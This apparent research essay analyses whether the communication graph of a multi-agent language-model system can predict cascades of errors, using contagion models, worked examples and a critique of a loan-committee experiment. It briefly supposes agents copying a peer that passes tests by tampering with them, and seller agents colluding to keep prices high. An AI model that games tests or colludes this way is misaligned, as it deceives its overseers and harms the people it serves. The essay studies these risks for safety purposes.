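# Why interaction topology alone fails to predict cascades among networked AI agents

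## Agent networks, contagion and the question of prediction

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. Developers often put several agents into one system, so that one writes code while another tests it, or a dozen work on separate parts of a large job. The agents act on one another's output, so a mistake or a bad habit in one can pass to the rest. A cascade occurs when such a problem spreads widely from a small start. For example, one agent misreads a figure, and soon most of the network is working from the wrong number.

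Social scientists have studied cascades among people for decades, including fashions, strikes, rumours and epidemics, and much of their work concerns the pattern of contacts. The operator of an agent network often knows this pattern before the agents send any messages, because the system's configuration specifies it. If the pattern alone were enough to forecast a cascade, the operator could do so with almost no effort.

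### How one agent's output reaches another

A language model works only from its training and the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. One agent influences another when software copies the first agent's output into the second's context window, or when the second opens a file the first has written. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers several such routes. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a subagent, which the main agent starts for a single job, returns its result to the main agent, while members of an "agent team" write to one another directly. Each member has a mailbox, which is a file on disk, and the team shares a list of tasks.

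Four arrangements recur in practice. One is the chain, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives MetaGPT and ChatDev as examples, two systems that divide software development into a sequence of roles. A false statement by the first agent reaches the last only if every agent in between passes it on.

A supervisor and its workers form a star network. The supervisor divides the job, assigns the pieces and merges the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this pattern for most uses. Workers reach each other only through the supervisor, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. An error could disappear in the same way, but a supervisor that accepts it can also send it to every worker at once.

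In all-to-all chat, every agent reads every other agent's messages, usually over several rounds of debate. The last arrangement needs no messages because the agents read from and write to a common store of files. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that worked in parallel on one codebase and produced a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions. Shared files can cause a problem of their own, in which one agent writes down a finding, a second adds a follow-up, the first responds, and the two continue without converging.

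*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a similar list of four types from earlier work: layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool. Real systems mix the types. Anthropic mentions a common hybrid in which a supervisor runs the overall workflow while the agents on one collaborative subtask share a store.

### The network as a graph

Mathematicians call such a pattern a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) writes the graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of channels. A channel (u, v) means that agent u can send messages to agent v. The system's topology is this graph.

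An example network has eight agents in two teams. A, B, C and D all exchange messages with one another, as do E, F, G and H, and a single link between D and E connects the teams. An agent's degree is its number of contacts, so A has degree 3 and D has degree 4. Its clustering is the share of pairs of its contacts that also exchange messages with each other. All three pairs of A's contacts do, so A's clustering is 1. D's four contacts form six pairs, of which only three exchange messages, so D's clustering is 0.5. The link between D and E is a long tie, which is a link between otherwise distant parts of the network, and it is the only route from one team to the other.

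Labels can mislead when drawing the graph of a real system. In the "chain" of *COOP²* (2026), agents speak in turn and each message goes to everyone who speaks later. With four agents, this creates six links instead of a strict chain's three, and the last agent reads three colleagues instead of one. Shared stores can also hide links. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, point out that a system can look like a sparse star, with each agent attached only to the centre, while a shared environment shows everything to everyone. Such a system is all-to-all for the purposes of contagion.

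Even an accurate graph shows only which messages are possible. Li and colleagues note that routing during the run and the demands of the task determine which messages are passed on towards the final output.

### Simple and complex contagion

After a message arrives, its effect depends on the adoption rule, which relates an agent's chance of taking up a state (an error, a belief, a behaviour) to what it sees others do. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) divides such rules into two families.

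In a simple contagion, one contact can be enough, and each further contact adds an independent chance of transmission. Colds and news of a football score both spread this way. If each exposure transmits the cold with probability P, the chance of catching it after n exposures is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With P at 0.1, ten exposures give a chance of about 65%, whether they come from ten people or from one person ten times.

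In a complex contagion, the source of each exposure matters because adoption needs reinforcement from at least two separate contacts. Centola and Macy give the urban legend as one example. A bizarre story is more credible when several people tell it, because it then seems less likely that one person made it up. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) uses the example of the fax machine. Someone who knows only one owner has little reason to buy a machine, however often that owner recommends it, but knowing several owners makes the purchase worthwhile.

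The two rules can produce very different results on the same network. Suppose a false claim starts with agent A in the eight-agent example, and each agent accepts it after hearing it once. B, C and D accept it first, then E, then F, G and H, so all eight agents hold it after three steps. Now suppose each agent must hear the claim from two different colleagues before accepting it. If only A starts with the claim, no other agent accepts it. If A and B both start with it, C and D accept it, but the spread stops there because E hears it only from D.

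Something similar happens among people. Guilbeault and colleagues observe that networks of casual ties that spread HIV quickly have failed to spread the measures that prevent it. A single carrier can pass on the virus, but an unfamiliar or difficult practice usually needs support from several contacts to spread. Content also affects how things spread within a single platform. In the Twitter studies they review, political hashtags spread like complex contagions and idiom-based hashtags spread like simple ones, apparently because using a political hashtag carries a social risk.

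### What can spread among agents

Three kinds of state deserve separate treatment. The first is errors and beliefs, such as a wrong figure, a false report, or an opinion about the answer to a question. The receiving agent adopts a claim, and whether it can check the claim depends on its tools and what else it knows. Where agents have different roles, some may be able to verify a message that others cannot, so a single network can contain several adoption rules.

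Rule-breaking can spread as behavior, without any false belief. An agent may see another agent pass a test by tampering with it and do the same, even if it recognizes that tampering breaks the rules. Its decision could depend on how many other agents cheat, whether anybody objected, or how much the cheaters benefited.

Collusion is coordination among agents for a joint gain at the expense of others, as when selling agents that should compete keep their prices high together. Like a fax machine, collusion benefits an agent only if others join in, so it probably needs reinforcement to spread. It may also spread by a route missing from any graph of messages, because sellers can watch each other's prices without exchanging messages.

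A model may not respond the same way to all three, even when the agents and the links between them stay the same.

### Mattering and sufficing

The question, then, is this. Given only the graph, can one say whether a cascade will happen and how far it will go?

Topology can matter to a cascade without sufficing to predict it, but these two claims get mixed up. Let S(G, R, s) be the share of agents that end up adopting a state, averaged over repeated runs, where G is the graph, R the adoption rule and s the set of agents that start with the state. Topology *matters* if changing G changes S while R and s stay fixed. Topology *suffices* if, with G and s fixed, S stays roughly the same for every rule R that the agents might plausibly follow.

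The eight-agent example shows that topology affects how far a claim spreads but is not enough to predict it. When A alone starts the claim, S ranges from one eighth to 1 depending on the rule, even though the graph stays the same. When A and B both start it under the stricter rule, the claim reaches half the network. If we add a link between C and E and another between D and F, it reaches the whole network, because E now hears it from C and D, F hears it from D and E, and the rest of the second team follows.

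Experiments with language models strongly support the first claim. Orogat and colleagues kept the model, prompts and tasks fixed and varied only which agents could talk to each other, in groups of 4 to 100. In large groups, success at coordination ranged from above 90% to below 30% depending on the structure. When the agents had to reach a consensus, only those in the all-to-all network did so consistently, taking three rounds at every group size. But the results also depended on the task. On small-world graphs, which have mostly local links plus a few long ties, 100 agents scored 0.98 on a colouring task, where each needs only to differ from its neighbours, but failed to reach consensus. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between structures mean little, but a gap that large is probably not due to chance. The experiments tested coordination rather than harmful cascades,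 but consensus does require information to reach every agent, and agents on the sparse graphs failed to achieve it.

In a smaller experiment, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) places three agents in a ring, where each reads the probabilities that its predecessor assigns to the possible answers. In the classical DeGroot model of opinion, agents move to a weighted average of their own belief and their neighbours' beliefs, so no belief can leave the range of the starting values. But on a medical question whose correct answer was COVID, all three language models ended up more confident in that answer than the most confident of them had been at the start. Knowing the ring and the DeGroot rule would therefore not have been sufficient to predict the drift, which in this case was toward the correct answer.

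The definition of sufficing depends heavily on the word "plausibly". If all language models responded to their peers in much the same way, whatever the content, researchers could measure R once and treat it as a constant, and the graph would suffice for practical purposes. Whether it does is therefore partly an empirical question, which depends on how widely measured adoption rules vary between models, tasks and kinds of content.

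The graph alone may not even show which of two designs is riskier, let alone predict the size of a cascade in either. Long ties speed up simple contagions, but Centola and Macy found that they can impede complex ones, so the riskier of two networks under one contagion rule may be the safer under another. However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long ties also speed up complex contagions when people sometimes adopt without the usual reinforcement.

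An analyst who summarizes a graph with standard measures also assumes an adoption rule, perhaps without noticing. The usual measure of distance in a network is the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, show that this measure assumes a simple contagion, which needs only one source to spread to a node. A contagion that needs two sources cannot travel along a path of single links. Rankings of the most central nodes make the same assumption.

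### Narrow and wide meanings of topology

Part of the disagreement over topology is about what the word means. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that topology decides whether a system of agents is safe. It uses "interaction topology" in a broad sense that covers the graph, the order in which agents speak and the way their outputs are combined. In the narrow sense, the term means only the graph. Swapping the first and last agents in a chain of four changes the topology in the broad sense but leaves the shape of the graph the same. The same is true when a committee's central node switches from counting votes to weighing arguments.

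*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines communication topology, the set of links between agents, separately from orchestration policy, which covers how the system merges outputs, whether a supervisor can overrule a worker and when the work ends. However, the experiments change both together. In the "independent" design, agents send their results to an aggregator that joins them without comparing them, while in the "centralized" design a supervisor checks the work. Across 260 configurations, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent design and 4.4-fold in the centralized one. The supervisor's checking, rather than the topology, may account for much of this difference.

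The size of the figures also needs careful interpretation, because they are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The ratio of failed tasks between multi-agent and single-agent runs was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Since the independent agents never read one another's work, the 17.2 figure describes errors that reach the final output unchecked, not contagion between peers.

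The more the definition of topology includes, the easier it is for topology to be enough to predict cascades. If the definition also included the adoption rule, topology would be enough by definition and the claim would be empty. From here on, "topology" without a qualifier has the narrow meaning, which leaves open whether topology is enough.

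## One network, several contagion rules

In the eight-agent example, much of the difference between the two rules came from a weak point, the single link between the teams. A network with no weak point can also produce anything from a full cascade to none, depending on the contagion rule.

### A ring of 20 agents

Suppose 20 agents, numbered 1 to 20, form a ring in which each exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on either side. Agent 5, for example, exchanges messages with agents 3, 4, 6 and 7. All positions are equivalent, with degree 4 and a clustering coefficient of 0.5. Agents 1 and 2 start with a false claim. At each step, each agent that doesn't hold the claim checks its contacts and adopts it if enough of them do. No agent ever gives the claim up.

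If an agent adopts the claim once one of its contacts has, the claim spreads two places in each direction per step. Six agents hold it after the first step, then 10, 14 and 18, and all 20 hold it after the fifth.

If an agent adopts the claim only after two of its contacts have, agent 3 adopts in the first step because it reads both starters. Agent 4 reads only one starter, agent 2, so it must wait until agent 3 adopts. The claim advances one place in each direction per step and takes 9 steps to reach every agent.

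If an agent needs to read three adopters before it adopts, nobody else adopts, because agent 3 reads only two and no agent reads more. Adding more adjacent starters hardly helps, because an agent just outside the block has only two contacts inside it. Even 17 adjacent starters would fail to convert the remaining three agents.

The starters' positions also affect the two rules in opposite ways. If agents 1 and 11, on opposite sides of the ring, start with the claim, it spreads faster than before under the one-contact rule because it spreads from two places at once. Under the two-contact rule, it stalls immediately because no agent reads both starters. Two starters can trigger a cascade under that rule only if they are at most four places apart.

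| Adopting contacts needed | Starters side by side | Starters on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| One | All 20 agents, in 5 steps | All 20 agents, in 3 steps |
| Two | All 20 agents, in 9 steps | Only the 2 starters |
| Three | Only the 2 starters | Only the 2 starters |

With adjacent starters, the final share S ranges from 0.1 to 1 on the same graph. The ring is artificial because its agents are identical and respond deterministically. Relaxing these assumptions changes the results, but the graph alone is still not enough to predict a cascade.

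### One threshold in a crowd of a hundred

Agents in a real system may differ in how easily they follow others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much such differences can matter with the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Everyone sees everyone else, so the network is all-to-all. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins.

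In the first crowd, the 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each value. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, which raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

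In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then the share rioting at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. F(1%) is 2% in the first crowd, so one rioter becomes two, but it is 1% in the second, so the riot stays at one person.

Granovetter's example depends on a carefully placed gap, but smoother distributions can also produce sudden jumps. When thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, the final number of rioters depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters increases gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point.

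Granovetter also added social ties, by letting people give more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers'. The effect of these ties in simulations depended on the crowd's thresholds. They made little difference to the altered crowd, which produces one rioter without them and rarely produced more than five to ten with them. In the original crowd, which produces 100 rioters without ties, they could reduce the total to one, and this was the most common result.

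This extreme sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance, averaging about 3%, of acting against their threshold. They drew groups of 100 from a population with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, Granovetter's critical case. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the groups, while the other groups fell short. With noise, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 steps. The noise made the outcome easier to predict because someone always joined before their threshold was reached, which kept the riot growing where a gap between thresholds would have stopped it.

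The effect was much weaker in groups of 10, which stayed hard to predict even with noise. Many teams of AI agents are closer to that size than to 100. Noise can also make outcomes less predictable. Macy and Evtushenko found that chance actions sometimes set off a riot in crowds with too few instigators, which would reliably stay calm under exact thresholds.

### When extra links help and when they block

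In Granovetter's crowd, everyone is linked to everyone else. Most agent networks have fewer links, so their designers must choose how many to include. Whether an extra link makes a cascade more likely depends on the adoption rule, as the mathematics of early growth shows.

Consider a large random graph, in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. Let z be the average degree and pₖ the share of agents with degree k. Under a simple contagion, each link from an adopter transmits the state with probability T. A contact reached by following a link tends to be better connected than average, because agents with many links sit at the end of more of them. The chance that it has degree k is kpₖ/z. If it adopts, it can pass the state on to its k − 1 other contacts. The reproduction number, the average number of new adopters that each adopter causes early on, is therefore

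R₀ = T × Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z.

The spread can grow into a cascade if R₀ is above 1. On this kind of graph the sum equals z², so R₀ is T times z. Each extra link raises R₀, as long as the existing links transmit as well as before.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out the equivalent condition for threshold rules. In this model, an agent adopts when at least a fraction φ of its contacts have adopted. When a cascade starts from one agent in a large, sparse random graph, hardly anybody has two adopting contacts. The state can therefore spread at first only through agents that a single contact can convert, those with φ no greater than 1/k. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. If ρₖ is the share of agents with degree k that are vulnerable, a large cascade is possible when

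Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z.

This is the simple-contagion condition with ρₖ in place of T. T is the same however many contacts an agent has, while ρₖ falls as the number of contacts, k, rises. A single adopter makes up a third of what an agent with three contacts sees, but only a tenth of what an agent with ten contacts sees.

With a threshold of 0.18 for everyone, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 20% of its total. An agent with six is not, because one contact is only about 17%. Dividing the left side of Watts's condition by z gives a growth number that can be compared with R₀:

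| Average degree z | Simple contagion, T = 0.5 | Threshold rule, φ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.34 |

Under the threshold rule, adding links at first connects vulnerable agents to one another, but later gives agents so many contacts that few remain vulnerable. Solving the condition numerically shows that cascades are possible at average degrees between about 1.02 and 5.76. The formula assumes an infinite network, and in simulations of 1,000 agents, Watts put the critical points at 1.05 and 6.14.

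Near the lower end of this range, cascades come in all sizes, with small ones the most common. Near the upper end, almost every starting shock dies out immediately, but one that reaches the connected group of vulnerable agents can spread through nearly the whole network. At the upper critical point, Watts saw one such cascade in 1,000 trials. An operator who ran 100 tests on a system with those odds would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

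In the sparsest networks where cascades can occur, a cascade is far more likely to start from the best-connected agent than from an average one. In the densest, most agents have a similar number of contacts, so the best-connected agent has much less of an advantage. An operator who guards only the hubs therefore gets less protection in a dense network.

All this depends on the threshold being a fraction. If agents need a fixed number of adopting contacts, an additional link can only help the spread, as *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* points out. Centola and Macy attribute the difference to whether non-adopters count as evidence against adopting. Someone deciding whether to stop littering may be influenced by neighbours who still litter, so the fraction matters, while someone judging an urban legend may consider only how many people have told it. Adding colleagues can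 protect an AI agent from a false claim if the agent treats their silence about it as disagreement, but otherwise they are only further sources of the claim.

### Long ties and wide bridges

A designer can also keep the number of links fixed and change where they go. Granovetter (1973) argued that ties between casual acquaintances are especially valuable for diffusion because they tend to connect distant parts of society. Close friends often share friends, so a rumour that passes between them keeps reaching people who have already heard it. He applied this claim to "whatever is to be diffused".

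Centola and Macy object to the word "whatever", and the ring of 20 shows why. Suppose we replace the link between agents 3 and 4 with a long tie between agents 3 and 12. Agents 1 and 2 start with the claim, as before. Under the one-contact rule, the claim reaches everyone in 4 steps instead of 5, because it jumps across the ring.

Under the two-contact rule, the same change slows full adoption from 9 steps to 15. Agent 12 hears the claim early, but from only one contact, so it does nothing. Agent 4 has lost one of the two contacts it needed, so the claim stops on that side and has to reach the remaining agents from the other direction. If a long tie between agents 20 and 8 also replaces the link between agents 19 and 20, the claim stops on both sides, and only four agents ever hold it. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* describes one such rewiring as enough to prevent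 a full cascade, but on a ring it stops the claim on only one side.

Centola and Macy explain the result by the width of a bridge, which is the number of links between one neighbourhood and the next. If each agent needs *a* adopting contacts, the first agent across a bridge needs *a* links from the other side. The next needs only *a* − 1, because the first is now an adopting contact. The bridge must therefore contain *a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 links, or *a*(*a* + 1)/2. This is one link for the one-contact rule, three for the two-contact rule and six for the three-contact rule. Bridges between neighbouring groups on the ring of 20 have exactly three links, so the two-contact rule can spread there but needs all three, and the three-contact rule cannot spread.

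Some rewiring can also help complex contagions when bridges have spare links. On a ring where each agent has 10 contacts, the bridges contain 15 links, and the two-contact rule requires only three of them. Moving a few of the others creates shortcuts without breaking the local route.

Centola and Macy found the same pattern in simulations of 40,000 agents on a grid, each with eight contacts. Under the two-contact rule, a small amount of random rewiring had no benefit, and a moderate amount sped up the spread. As rewiring increased further, the spread went abruptly from succeeding in almost every trial to succeeding in almost none. Under the one-contact rule, more rewiring always made the spread faster.

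### Centola's online experiment

These simulations assume an adoption rule. Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) tested whether clustering helps a behaviour spread among real people, without setting the rule they followed. The study recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but received an email whenever one registered for a new health forum. Only participants could learn about or use the forum, so advertising and outside friends could not affect the result.

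Centola ran six trials, each with a pair of networks. In one network, a person's buddies were often buddies of each other. In the other, random rewiring had removed most of this clustering while leaving everyone with the same number of buddies. The networks had 98, 128 or 144 members with six or eight buddies each, and Centola randomly assigned each participant to one of the two networks. One member sent the first invitations, and each trial ran for three weeks.

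The behaviour reached an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third invitation raised the likelihood further, but by less. Additional invitations had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many.

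Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that topology affects how a behaviour spreads among people. But the participants cannot have been following a strict two-contact rule. Each trial began with one starter, so under that rule nobody else would have registered, yet more than a third of the people in the random networks did. Many people adopted without reinforcement, although reinforcement made adoption more likely.

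### When some agents adopt without reinforcement

The main reply to Centola and Macy centres on that possibility. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel, Rahimian and Sen observe that studies of people generally find substantial adoption after contact with a single adopter. In the recent studies they examined, an additional adopting contact raised the adoption rate by less than a factor of five, whereas under a strict threshold the contact that meets the threshold would raise it from zero.

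They start with a ring like the one above, in which each of n agents has two contacts on either side. Under the strict two-contact rule, a claim takes about n/2 steps to go round. They then keep each agent's links to its immediate neighbours but replace the links to its second-nearest neighbours with random ones. Under the strict rule, the claim would now usually stop spreading. But suppose an agent with only one adopting neighbour on the ring still adopts with a small probability q at each step.

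The claim first spreads slowly along the ring, taking about 1/q steps per new agent. As the block of adopters grows, more random links lead out of it. Once the block contains roughly √n agents, two of those links are likely to land on the same distant agent. That agent then has the two contacts it needs, and it starts a new block. The total time is on the order of √n/q, ignoring a slowly growing factor. For large n this is much shorter than n/2, as long as q is well above 1/√n.

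In simulations with 1,000 agents, Eckles and colleagues found that adoption spread faster on the rewired network once q, the probability of adopting below the threshold, exceeded 0.0074. To rule out a probability that high with 95% confidence, an experimenter would need to show an agent a single adopter about 400 times without it ever adopting. A short test could therefore suggest a strict threshold, which favours the original network, when the agent's true rule favours the rewired one.

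Long ties did not always help in their study. Rewiring only a few links, fewer than the order of √n, slowed the spread, much as it did on the ring of 20. The few long ties rarely met at the same agent, and each missing local link caused a delay.

Speed is only one measure of spread, and Eckles and colleagues assume that adopters keep influencing others indefinitely. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, also measured how far a behaviour spreads and varied how long each adopter stays influential. In their model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability p₁ until a person has met a set number of different adopters. After that, the probability is p₂, which is at least as high. Setting p₁ to 0, p₂ to 1 and the number of adopters to two gives the strict two-contact rule, while setting p₁ equal to p₂ gives simple contagion.

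Clustering exposes fewer people to a behaviour but gives them more reinforcement. Suppose that everyone has six contacts and that three neighbouring people adopt first. In a random network, these adopters are in contact with 14 other people, nearly all of whom know only one of them. In a clustered ring, they are in contact with only six others, but most of those know at least two adopters, which makes them more likely to adopt the behaviour themselves.

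Wan and colleagues found that random networks spread the behaviour as far as clustered networks or farther in most cases, even when reinforcement raised the chance of adoption. Under the conditions that most favoured clustered networks, they spread it farther by at least 5% in at most 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. Their advantage shrank when people had more contacts, needed more of them for reinforcement or stayed influential for longer. In those cases, clustering tended to help only when p₁ was close to 0 and p₂ close to 1.

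This finding is consistent with Centola's experiment, but it means the experiment is a poor basis for a general rule that clustering spreads behaviour better. The 22% share is not the probability that clustering helps in a real system, because real behaviours may not be spread evenly over the possible values of p₁ and p₂.

For a network of AI agents, the safer of two designs may depend on how often an agent adopts after seeing just one other do so, which can only be determined by measuring response curves. It also depends on how long an adopter stays influential. A claim in a shared file can influence every agent that opens the file until somebody corrects it, while a chat message may lose its influence once it drops out of the context window. Even with the same model and graph, which design is safer could therefore depend on where the agents write.

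### Paths that run one way

The adoption rule also affects which routes a contagion can take. A simple contagion can cross any two-way link in either direction. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, show that when adoption needs reinforcement, a contagion often can't cross a link in both directions, even if all links are two-way and all agents are alike.

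In the eight-agent example, A to D form one team and E to H the other. The links C–E, D–E and D–F now join the teams, and every agent follows the two-contact rule. As before, a claim that the whole first team holds spreads to the second. A claim that the whole second team holds also spreads to the first, because D hears it from E and F, C then hears it from D and E, and the others follow.

If the link A–F replaces D–F, the first team can still convert the second, because E hears the claim from C and D, and F hears it from A and E. But the second team can no longer convert the first. A hears the claim only from F, while C and D hear it only from E, so none of them has two sources. The teams still have three two-way links between them, but the claim can now spread between them in only one direction. Under the one-contact rule, it could still spread in both.

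In simulations on artificial and real social networks, Tschofenig and Guilbeault found that routes became more one-sided as adoption required more reinforcement. The pattern also held when they allowed some adoption below the threshold. They also proved that two groups can be connected by an asymmetric bridge in many more ways than by a symmetric one, so a bridge of several links that forms at random will usually favour spread in one direction.

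They also found that contagions needing more reinforcement tended to flow from the edge of a network towards its best-connected members, while simpler ones tended to flow outwards. In an extreme example, a supervisor reads messages from ten workers, and each worker reads only the supervisor. If every agent needs two adopting contacts, two mistaken workers can convince the supervisor, but the supervisor can never convince a worker. If one contact is enough, a mistaken supervisor can convince all ten workers at once. An operator deciding whether to check the supervisor's incoming or outgoing messages would need to know which rule the agents follow.

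## A credit committee of AI agents

On the ring of 20 agents, changing the rule was enough to prevent a full cascade. Bajaj and colleagues, however, argue that the safety and fairness of a system of language-model agents depend on its interaction topology, not on the models' size or alignment (how well training has fitted their behaviour to human intentions). Their evidence is an experiment in which groups of agents decide on loan applications, and it is the strongest support for the view that topology determines the outcome.

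Bajaj and colleagues created 5,760 synthetic applicants from every combination of 12 names (chosen to suggest ethnicity), five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents assess each applicant. They run the same model, but their prompts give them different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each agent returns a decision, a confidence score and a short rationale.

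In the sequential design, each agent reads the application and the full output of all the agents before it, and the last agent makes the binding decision. This is a chain in the same loose sense as the one in *COOP²*. In the parallel design, the four agents read only the application, and a fifth agent, the judge, reads their outputs and decides.

The experiment used two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a Qwen model with 72 billion. It tested the Llama models in all 24 possible orders of the four roles and Qwen in eight.

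### Twenty-four orders of the same four roles

Approval rates depended heavily on who spoke when. They were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest and highest approval in the chain | Approval by the parallel committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 24 | 36.4% and 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 70B | 24 | 71.5% and 93.2% | 81.7% |
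| Qwen 72B | 8 | 71.5% and 93.0% | Not reported |

Bajaj and colleagues give more than one version of these ranges. In their main text, the small model's rates run from 67% to just above 95%, and the 70B model's spread is 14 percentage points. A few lines later, the spreads are 59 points and more than 21, which match the appendix figures in the table. In one chart caption, the small model's highest rate is 97.8%. The appendix figures are the best to use because they are reported with the number of orders they are based on.

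The 59-point spread is large, but the graph has the same shape in all 24 orders. Naming the nodes would distinguish the orders, since it would show whether the data scientist reads the risk manager or the other way round. But if all four agents had the same prompt, swapping them would change nothing. The effect requires roles that judge differently and agents that defer to whoever came before, neither of which is part of a graph.

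The figures also contradict Bajaj and colleagues' claim that sensitivity to order grows with model size. The spread falls from 59 points in the 3B model to about 22 in the 70B model, and the standard deviation across orders falls from 19.0 to 6.1.

### Agreement and correction

Their better evidence about size is how often agents in the chain agreed. Agents running the 3B model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while agents running the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that deliberation among large models is mostly illusory, because the first agent's decision passes down the chain unchanged.

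High agreement alone would not prove this, since four copies of a capable model may reach the same verdict on the same application without influencing one another. But changing the agents' order moved approval by 22 points, which suggests that influence played a part, since order could not have had this effect if all the agents would have agreed anyway.

Still, the results are hard to reconcile. The first agent reads only the application, so its verdict should be the one it would give alone. If the others agree with it almost every time, the chain's approval rate should be close to the first role's solo rate, and approval rates should vary about as much between orders as between roles working alone. Yet Bajaj and colleagues report that the solo rates are much closer together than the chains' rates. Perhaps "agreement" means something looser here than an identical verdict, or perhaps the remark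 about solo rates applies only to the small model.

The 3B and 70B chains have the same graph, roles and applications. They differ in how readily an agent departs from what it has read, which is its adoption rule. The correction rates therefore count against the thesis only if they are taken at face value.

Wording mattered too. When an earlier agent hedged, for example by describing a risk as slightly elevated but acceptable, later risk managers treated the phrase as a warning, and denial rates were 23% higher than when the same data came in neutral language.

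### The committee that approved almost everyone

The parallel design removes the problem of order because none of the four agents reads another's output. But with the 3B model, the committee approved 98.3% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Gaps between demographic groups shrank because the committee approved nearly everyone, but it no longer distinguished good risks from bad ones, a failure Bajaj and colleagues call functional collapse. In the chain, the same model approved 73% of applicants with low scores and 88% of those with high scores.

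The 70B model did not collapse. Its committee approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The same change from chain to committee raised the 3B model's average approval rate by almost 17 points but lowered the 70B model's by only 1.4.

Bajaj and colleagues call the collapse "scale-dependent" and attribute it to a judge too weak to weigh conflicting advice. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the thesis that scale is not what matters. They ran only one parallel condition per model, so their results cannot separate the effect of the committee's structure from that of its judge. A simple check would be to put a 70B judge over the same four 3B agents without changing any of the links.

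Much of the dispute therefore depends on how topology is defined. In the wide sense that Bajaj and colleagues use, their experiment shows that topology can move an approval rate by 59 points. In the narrow sense, the experiment changes topology only once, from chain to committee, and the result of that change depends on the model. Their advice that developers test a system under many orders and voting arrangements before deploying it is sound in either sense, because a developer who had tested only one order of the 3B agents could have been badly misled.

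### How careful agents can herd

Bajaj and colleagues explain the agreement among large models as an information cascade, a term from economics. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, define it as a situation in which someone who has watched others act does best to disregard their own information and follow the others. Banerjee (1992) reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Each person has good reason to copy, because those who acted earlier may know something, but copying is inefficient for the group because the copiers' own information goes unused.

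Suppose agents judge in turn whether a borrower will repay, and both outcomes are equally likely at the start. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time, and sees all earlier verdicts. When the evidence for and against repayment is evenly balanced, the agent tosses a coin.

The first agent follows its own evidence. The second gives the same verdict if its evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both say no, the third agent can infer that the first had unfavorable evidence about the borrower and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh one piece of favorable evidence, so the third agent says no regardless of its own evidence. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's verdict. It is in the same position as the third and also says no, as does every agent after it.

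The chance that the first two agents are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The line therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. One agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even a very long line is only slightly better.

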